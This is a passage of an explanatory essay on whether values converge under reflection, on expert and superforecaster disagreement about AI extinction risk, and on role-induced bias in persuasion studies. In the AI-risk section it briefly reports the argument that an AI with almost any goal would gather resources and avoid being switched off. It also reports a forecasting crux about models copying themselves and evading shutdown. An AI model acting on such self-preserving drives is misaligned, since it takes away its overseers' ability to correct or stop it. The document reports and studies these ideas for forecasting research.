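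Derek Parfit also predicted agreement, but for a different reason. He thought moral truths exist whether or not anyone accepts them, and that people in ideal conditions would mostly recognise them. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories recommend the same principles, and compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. He accepted that deep disagreement in ideal conditions would make it hard to believe that we can recognise moral truths.

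In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that the best explanation for differences between moral codes is that people grow up in different ways of life. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. One reply is that societies apply the same basic principles to different circumstances. Mackie thought this explained only some of the disagreement, because many moral judgments are immediate reactions and don't come from a general principle.

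Sharon Street points out that reflection starts from values shaped by natural selection, such as caring for one's children. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have pushed us towards them. Street thinks that caring for children helped our ancestors to survive whether or not it was morally right, and that this is a simpler explanation than the one a defender of such truths could give, that recognising them helped our ancestors to survive. She also argues that someone could have monstrous values and be consistent. An ideally coherent Caligula who knew all the facts and still wanted above all to torture people would not be making a mistake by his own standards.

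Even one person's ideal advisor might not reach a verdict. David Sobel points out that the advisor would have to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them properly. But not knowing the alternatives may be part of what it is like to live in a traditional religious community. An advisor who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience life there as its members do. If the advisor instead lives each life in turn and forgets the others, it is unclear how to combine the results into a single judgment.

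### What the evidence can settle

The growing gap between countries is weak evidence against Smith and Parfit, because neither claims that people with ordinary knowledge and habits will agree. The finding that adults' values are stable is weak evidence too. Values may be stable because people rarely do the kind of thinking that might change their values, or because such thinking rarely changes them, and surveys don't distinguish between the two.

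Past agreement is equally weak evidence that values converge on reflection. People can come to share a view because they face the same laws or the same pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their agreement with other Americans isn't good evidence that reflection favours monogamy.

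Disagreements that disappear when people learn the facts support a limited form of convergence. But when Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots arguing from one of two moral theories, the two groups' views moved apart. This suggests that where people end up can depend on which arguments they hear, though each person heard only one side. A better test would give people with opposed values the same facts and the best arguments on every side, and vary only the order. If they were still far apart after months, the case for convergence would be weaker.

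No experiment could test fully ideal conditions for reflection. The prediction that values would converge under them also risks being true by definition, because someone who expects convergence can always say that those who still disagree haven't reflected enough. To avoid this, people who predict convergence should describe the conditions in advance, without mentioning the conclusion that people are supposed to reach. The agreement theorems can't replace the missing experimental evidence, because they concern probabilities and not what people ultimately want.

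### Acting only on what people would agree about

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a way to use ideal reflection without assuming that everyone would reach the same conclusions. He asks what a very powerful AI should do for humanity if its designers could make it do what they intended. He proposes that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, and then act on the wishes that cohere.

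In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so he would want box B if he knew. Harder cases involve predicting how someone's values would develop. Yudkowsky says the prediction may be too uncertain, the person's wishes may contradict one another, or the result may be so far from their present views that they couldn't understand it.

Coherence here depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. In the original proposal, the AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future, though Yudkowsky had doubts about building these rules in from the start. He thought it unlikely that a single unifying moral theory existed for everyone to find.

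Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, explains what to do when people's wishes don't cohere. Nearly everyone would presumably want an AI not to kill them for raw materials, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent such killing and leave the choice of toppings alone. If the method found no agreement on anything, the article suggests, its designers had probably chosen a silly way to work out what people want. That inference is reasonable for the question of whether to kill everyone, but less convincing for questions such as how to treat animals or how many people there should be, where lasting disagreement wouldn't be surprising.

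### Why reflection might drive people apart

In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more pessimistic about convergence. They doubt that most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and also want to act on it, even if AI gave everyone vastly more ability to reflect.

Today's agreement may be misleading because it mostly concerns things that are useful for many purposes. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying desires matters will both want to cure diseases. With enough technology, they would run out of shared projects, and one person's ideal life might look worthless to the other. People have also done little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a random walk. If two people start together and wander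 independently, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so after a hundred times as long it will be about ten times as great.

The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards a common destination, which Parfit and Smith would dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider both possibilities. If there are objective moral truths, people are more likely to discover them, but the truths may seem so strange or demanding that people ignore them or avoid learning about them. If there are none, people may not end up agreeing, because they start with different intuitions and have different ideas of what counts as good reflection. Even two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences were best.

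Their standard for convergence is very demanding. They think most of the future's value depends on getting many details right, so two people who agreed on nearly everything might still each see the other's ideal future as a great loss. Neighbours need far less agreement to decide on a carbon tax.

### Making a deal instead

People with different values can often do better by trading than by trying to convert each other. Suppose Nora wants to protect a forest, Paul wants lower fuel duty, and each mildly opposes what the other wants. The table shows how much each values getting their way on each issue.

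| | Forest | Fuel duty | If they split the difference on both | If each wins the issue they care about most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Paul | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Both prefer the trade, and neither has changed their values or their opinion of either policy. The trade works because they care most about different things. If both cared most about the forest, they would have much less to offer each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about two people who value worship but believe in different gods. Each might get a better deal from an environmentalist than from the other believer.

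Philosophers use the term "moral trade" for trades people make to improve the world by their own values. In one of the essay's examples, Bob starts recycling, which Annie cares a great deal about, and in return she stops littering, which matters just as much to him. On a larger scale, a group that wanted a good life for people in our galaxy could leave the rest of the universe to a group that wanted as much happiness as possible, and both could get nearly everything they hoped for. Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral trade is a more realistic route to a very good future than waiting for everyone to agree.

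Deals need some way to make people keep their promises, and the people affected need enough power to be worth bargaining with. A majority that can ban what a minority values has little reason to trade. Some people will also refuse deals on principle. For example, someone can believe that buying carbon offsets makes the world better and still think it's wrong to buy them.

Bargaining also creates an incentive to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky imagines that if negotiations fail, a randomly chosen person gets to decide everything. 99% of people would create a future worth 1 for everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. The expected value of failure is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 99% would therefore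 do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise of no harm. Because the danger lies in what happens when talks fail, people with opposed values should try to agree on a safe default before they start bargaining.

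## Experts arguing about AI risk

Forecasters and specialists have spent months arguing about whether AI will wipe out humanity and ended up almost as far apart as they started. They could explain each other's arguments but found no question about the next few years whose answer was likely to settle the dispute. Progress in AI has since changed how important many people expect the technology to be, which is different from how dangerous they think it is.

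### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. The 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate.

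This is better than rewarding persuasion alone, since nobody gains by talking others into a mistake. But it can't do much for a question about 2100, because nobody will know the answer for decades. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
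| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear war and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They note that this would be puzzling if the participants reasoned like the people in the agreement theorems. They suggest that people search for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when a wrong forecast is less likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other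 people's long-range forecasts would be.

The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because anyone who sincerely thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it is very capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The mistake about other people's forecasts is harder to explain by that belief. But both findings concern the most worried participants, and a sceptic is just as unlikely to be embarrassed by a forecast for 2100.

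### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and one main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the other 11, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, to put the risk above 10%.

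The sceptics read essays arguing for concern and questioned outside specialists. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with an opponent, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
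|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians fell by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. In log-odds, where a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as large, it fell by only 8%. Nearly all the movement in percentage points came from the concerned side. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

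Even this convergence may have had little to do with the debate. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the subject was getting heavy news coverage. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which may have come from the discussions. The project had no control group, so there is no way to tell how much the concerned participants would have changed their forecasts that spring without meeting the sceptics.

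In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together under agreed rules. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of those scholars had run studies together and learned when each side's theory held, but the people arguing about AI could not run an experiment to test their claims about the year 2100.

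### Were they talking past each other?

When the tournament results came out, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before. They might not have been able to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

The 2023 project is fairly good evidence against this explanation. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each side's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents wrote. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everybody is hard, that people would respond to early signs of danger, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned participants argued that AI was improving quickly, that nobody knew how to make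 very capable systems reliably pursue what people want, and that competition would make companies careless. They also thought an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left one out, that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive. The omission may matter a great deal. Suppose a forecaster lists five independent events, each with a 50% chance. If catastrophe requires all five, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but if survival requires all five, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. One concerned participant called these ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". The sceptics could repeat most of the concerned group's arguments without having considered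 the problem with failure as the default.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that there is no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. That is true, but nobody has tried spending that long, and the concerned participants spent much less time on the project than the sceptics did.

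### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues hoped that the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, because events by 2030 might then settle much of the argument. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, each person estimated the chance of a "yes" and their credence in catastrophe if that happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate the credence after a "no".

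One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table shows two participants' answers, under the aliases the researchers gave them. Their result was the median among all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

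| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Credence after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would push the two further apart and a "no" would bring them closer. To weigh these outcomes, the researchers needed a single probability of a "yes". They multiplied the two people's odds and took the square root, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

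$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7 \text{ points}$$

The expected gap is 1 point smaller than the present gap, a reduction of about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, which gives 5.35%. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where METR finds nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried.

The figure is so small because credences already allow for evidence that may arrive. By Yael's own estimate of the chance of a "yes", the two possible later credences average out to 22.9%, where Yael is now. The same is true of Blake. The gap can shrink in expectation only because they disagree about how likely a "yes" is. As long as Yael stays the more worried of the two:

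$$\text{expected narrowing} = (p_Y - r)\,\Delta_Y + (r - p_B)\,\Delta_B$$

Here *p* is each person's chance of a "yes", *r* is 22.2%, a value between those two chances, and Δ is how many percentage points higher the person's credence would be after a "yes" than after a "no". For this pair, the result is 0.093 × 11.1 + 0.072 × 0.024, or about 1 point. It would have been zero if they had agreed on the chance of a "yes".

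For the answer to one question to close most of a large gap between two sides, they would have to disagree strongly about that answer, and learning it would have to change at least one side's view enormously. These conditions seldom occur together. Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary example in which Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and to below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they would almost completely agree, because their disagreement about extinction was really about economic growth.

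The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance of explosive growth (the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year by 2070), and the median sceptic gave 2%. Participants disagreed just as much about what such growth would mean for the danger from AI. Ten thought it would be a sign of greater danger, and four thought it made no difference. The other eight thought it would be a sign of less danger, perhaps because it would show that people could control powerful AI. Learning whether explosive growth had happened would be expected to widen the gap between the median concerned participant and the median sceptic on AI risk.

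The sceptics' low starting point also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone with a credence of 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if METR had found those dangerous abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that happening.

So near-term disagreements don't explain most of the dispute, at least when each question is taken alone. Several surprises at once could matter much more, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about that. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned participants often said new policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts because of the political response to AI.

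### Different clocks

Although their headline numbers differed, both sides thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

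At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Median probability | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

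The concerned group's final median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Over a thousand years, the two groups' medians for that wider set were close, at 40% and 30%. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from asking about less extreme outcomes, and the rest comes from the longer period.

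This suggests that two people arguing about whether AI is dangerous should first check which outcome and which century each has in mind. They may also be able to agree on policy without agreeing on the probabilities. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, thought that both groups' views supported many of the same precautions. The groups would probably still disagree about expensive precautions, because someone who expects the danger to come mostly after 2100 has more reason to wait.

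### Different ideas of good evidence

Some of the disagreement seems to go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and they thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

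Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. The sceptics' most informative near-term question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic said this would make no difference. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such changes of mind as a sign of important new evidence, rather than as something to copy. If so, the result supports Nyhan's advice to work through people the audience already trusts.

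It is less clear whether the two groups have different worldviews in general. Another commenter on the institute's summary argued that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side, and that they might reason quite differently about other subjects. Karger cites, as evidence for a broader difference, that people in the tournament who were more worried about one risk tended to be more worried about others. Researchers could test the idea properly by giving the same people an unrelated dispute and seeing whether those who trusted theory about AI did so again.

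### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

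| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, this should raise one's trust in the experts on AI progress. But the four results shouldn't be counted as independent evidence, since they all partly reflect the same general improvement in AI.

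The experts did worse on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

People who had made more accurate short-run forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction, so the results don't settle who is right about 2100. But they undermine one reason for low estimates, the expectation that AI will progress slowly. They bear much less on whether capable AI would want to harm people, or whether people could stop it.

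### What nine months of events changed

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares two rounds of answers to a question about how much AI will affect society by 2040. People answered on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

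| Mean expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups moved in the same direction, but by different amounts. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, because superforecasters started lower and moved further. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. The averages don't show that individuals moved in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

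**This question measured how important people expect AI to be, not how likely they think it is to cause extinction.** An invention as momentous as the rise of humans could be wonderful or terrible. Superforecasters, who had raised their estimate of AI's importance the most, were also the most optimistic about it. In the same survey, 69.8% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Convincing people that AI is important therefore doesn't count as convincing them that it is dangerous.

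Comparing the tournament with the panel gives only weak evidence that events persuade people when arguments fail. Participants in the two answered different questions, and new AI models are more direct evidence of AI's importance than of whether it will kill everyone. The panelists also spent those nine months reading arguments about AI as well as watching what it could do.

Their forecasts may still be too cautious. METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the best system to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

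### The same progress, different conclusions

One candidate crux from 2023 was whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a set of famous mathematical problems, such as the Collatz conjecture, by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. Neither expected the outcome to change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe much. The typical sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the typical concerned participant's would be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't.

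Others have found progress in mathematics much more persuasive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

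In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan draw a different conclusion from much the same progress. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would end in superintelligence, and they expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

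Answers in mathematics are relatively easy to check. Patel treats success there as a preview of what will happen in AI research, while Kapoor and colleagues think it is weaker evidence about work where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. The two sides assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence, as the two people did with the pesticide study. These are two prominent examples, so they don't show how common either reaction is.

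A useful crux for them might be whether AI gets much better over the next two years at long research projects that can't be marked automatically. If it does, Kapoor and colleagues would have reason to doubt the chasm. But they could still expect hospitals, courts and companies to change slowly, as several of the 2023 sceptics did. Patel's forecast is mainly about what AI will be able to do, while theirs is largely about how soon that will change the rest of the world, so both could be partly right.

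## Persuading people whose role or income favours one answer

People who have to argue for one side of a question tend to become a little more convinced of it, often within an hour, and hearing the other side doesn't undo this. But many people who resist a conclusion haven't deceived themselves. They may agree with it privately, or agree openly but not act on it, and in either case more arguments are unlikely to help.

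### Belief, speech and conduct

Suppose Vera manages a coal-fired power station, and an economist shows her good evidence that a carbon tax would cut emissions. The tax would also close the station. Her stake could affect what she believes, because she might look for flaws that she would overlook in research she liked. It could instead affect only what she says in front of her employer. Or she could accept the evidence, say so, and still campaign against the tax because she needs the salary.

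One can tell these apart by asking Vera for a private forecast, paying her if it is accurate, and comparing the forecast with what she says in public and what she does.

| What the stake shapes | Private forecast, paid for accuracy | What she tells colleagues | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Emissions won't fall | Emissions won't fall | Opposes the tax |
| Speech | Emissions will fall | Emissions won't fall | Opposes the tax |
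| Conduct only | Emissions will fall | Emissions will fall | Opposes the tax |

A person's sceptical private forecast doesn't prove that her job caused her doubt, since she may have good reasons for it. Testing that requires comparing people who saw the same evidence but had different stakes, ideally assigned by chance. Without random assignment, the belief may have come before the job, as when people join an AI company because they already think the technology is worth building.

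*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2019) cites research in which paying voters for accurate answers made their answers up to 80% less polarized. Some of those voters may have thought harder because they were paid, but much of their disagreement was probably insincere.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

The final version of the same paper, by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), covers four international debating competitions with 473 debaters from 58 countries. In each round, the organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the EU's freedom of movement, and randomly assigned each team a side. Teams then had 15 minutes to prepare for an hour-long debate. The debaters knew the assignment was random, so it gave them no evidence about which side was right.

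The researchers asked for the probability of factual statements that would help one side if true. One was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Each answer earned a lottery ticket, with this chance of winning a prize:

$$\text{chance of winning} = 1 - (R - r)^2$$

Here *r* is the probability the debater reports, and *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater with a credence of 0.7 expects a 79% chance of winning if they report 0.7, but only 70% if they claim to be certain it is true. Whatever their credence, debaters have the best chance of winning if they report it honestly.

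Debaters also bet on whether their motion's supporters would win most of the debates in *other* rooms, so confidence in their own skill did not affect the bet. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion. The table shows how much more supporters of the motion favoured it than opponents did.

| | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
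| Belief in helpful facts, in percentage points | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in their side, in percentage points (online competitions) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations, in steps on a nine-step scale | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The two sides had held the same factual beliefs at the start of the competition. The gaps in belief and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the gap in donations before the debate could have been due to chance. No change during the debate was distinguishable from zero. The study would probably have detected the change if the gap in factual beliefs had halved, but it could easily have missed a smaller fall.

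The debaters did listen to the other side. After the online debates, they could think of 3.5 arguments for it on average, up from 2.8 before. The debates also seem to have narrowed political differences in what debaters believed. Before speaking, debaters whose politics matched the motion leaned 4.6 points further than other debaters towards the facts that supported it. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political differences shrank because many people were arguing against their own politics, whereas the debate kept reinforcing the sides they had been randomly assigned.

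The effect arises partly because people look harder for arguments on their own side and then don't correct for it. In the 2019 version, which covered two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues found that this imbalance could explain about half of the effect. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence.

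The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, and being assigned a side for one afternoon is a poor proxy for a career spent on one side. But income can also shape belief. In one of those laboratory studies, of 99 people, a commission for recommending an investment made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to buy it for themselves.

### Bargaining over the same facts

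The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran experiments about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. Each pair of participants read the same 27 pages about the accident. Each participant privately guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a reward for coming close, and said what settlement they thought was fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a sum, and both paid legal fees for every five minutes they took.

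*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people playing a motorcyclist in a legal dispute with a driver predicted awards almost twice as large, on average, as people playing the driver did. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 1993 version of the experiment, the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement also differed by about $17,700. The further apart a pair's predictions were, the less likely they were to settle.

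A version from 1995 tested whether knowing one's side caused the problem. Some participants learned their role before reading the case, and others only after they had read it, predicted the award and judged what was fair. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated this experiment and again found that people settled less often if they knew their role from the start. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and one of the paper's analyses favoured no effect.

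Real negotiators' beliefs are harder to determine. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study that found a similar bias about fairness among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. But the negotiators' answers may have been strategic, as Autor (2006) notes in his lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*.

### Which remedies work

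In *Creating Convergence*, half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the average gap between their predictions was about $4,700, compared with $21,800. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. Those who were told expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

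Listing weaknesses may reduce bias less in people with more at stake. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested the technique on 468 law students. It reduced bias in their predictions of how a court would rule, but not in their views of what was fair. They also cite a study in which the technique did not work with practising lawyers on real cases, and another in which a €100 reward for accuracy did not remove students' bias.

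Reminders to be neutral don't seem to work either. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), law students argued a mock Supreme Court case. Over half of those arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those arguing against it. A message asking for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect. Students who learned their role half an hour before the argument were no less biased than those who learned it five days before. But both groups knew their side when they read the case, so assigning roles after the reading might still help.

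### Officials with evidence in front of them

Elected officials can be quite open to research, even though they have careers to protect. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. Those who then saw the result of a real trial moved their estimates towards it on average, although about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. The researchers found little sign that officials discounted bad news or interpreted the results to suit their existing views, but the researchers' estimates of these effects weren't very precise.

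In the other experiment, a random half of 1,818 mayors at a convention were invited to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Attending raised the chance that a mayor's municipality was sending such letters one to two years later from 32% to 42%. If the invitation affected only those who came, inviting a mayor raised the chance by about 4 percentage points (0.38 × 10).

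This is good evidence that information can change behaviour, although the session may also have worked by reminding mayors that tax collection was a problem. It is weaker evidence about persuading people against their interests, because the letters are cheap and bring in money, so most mayors had little reason to resist.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain about development programmes than researchers did, despite knowing less about them. Participants also responded more strongly to good news than to bad, and paid little attention to how uncertain the results were. People who run programmes have an obvious reason to hope they work, but optimists may also be more likely to go into policy, since jobs aren't assigned at random.

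Even officials who have asked for evidence often don't use it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities, most of them testing small changes to the wording or design of messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference to whether they did. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, notes that cities adopted 25% of the versions that had appeared to make things worse.

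Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the message before the trial. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, adoption was around 10% for new letters and more than 50 percentage points higher when the trial had changed an existing one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. Cost doesn't explain it, because they found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. A city that didn't act on a good result may have had no objection to it, in which case presenting the evidence again would not have solved the problem.

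### When a leading scientist dies

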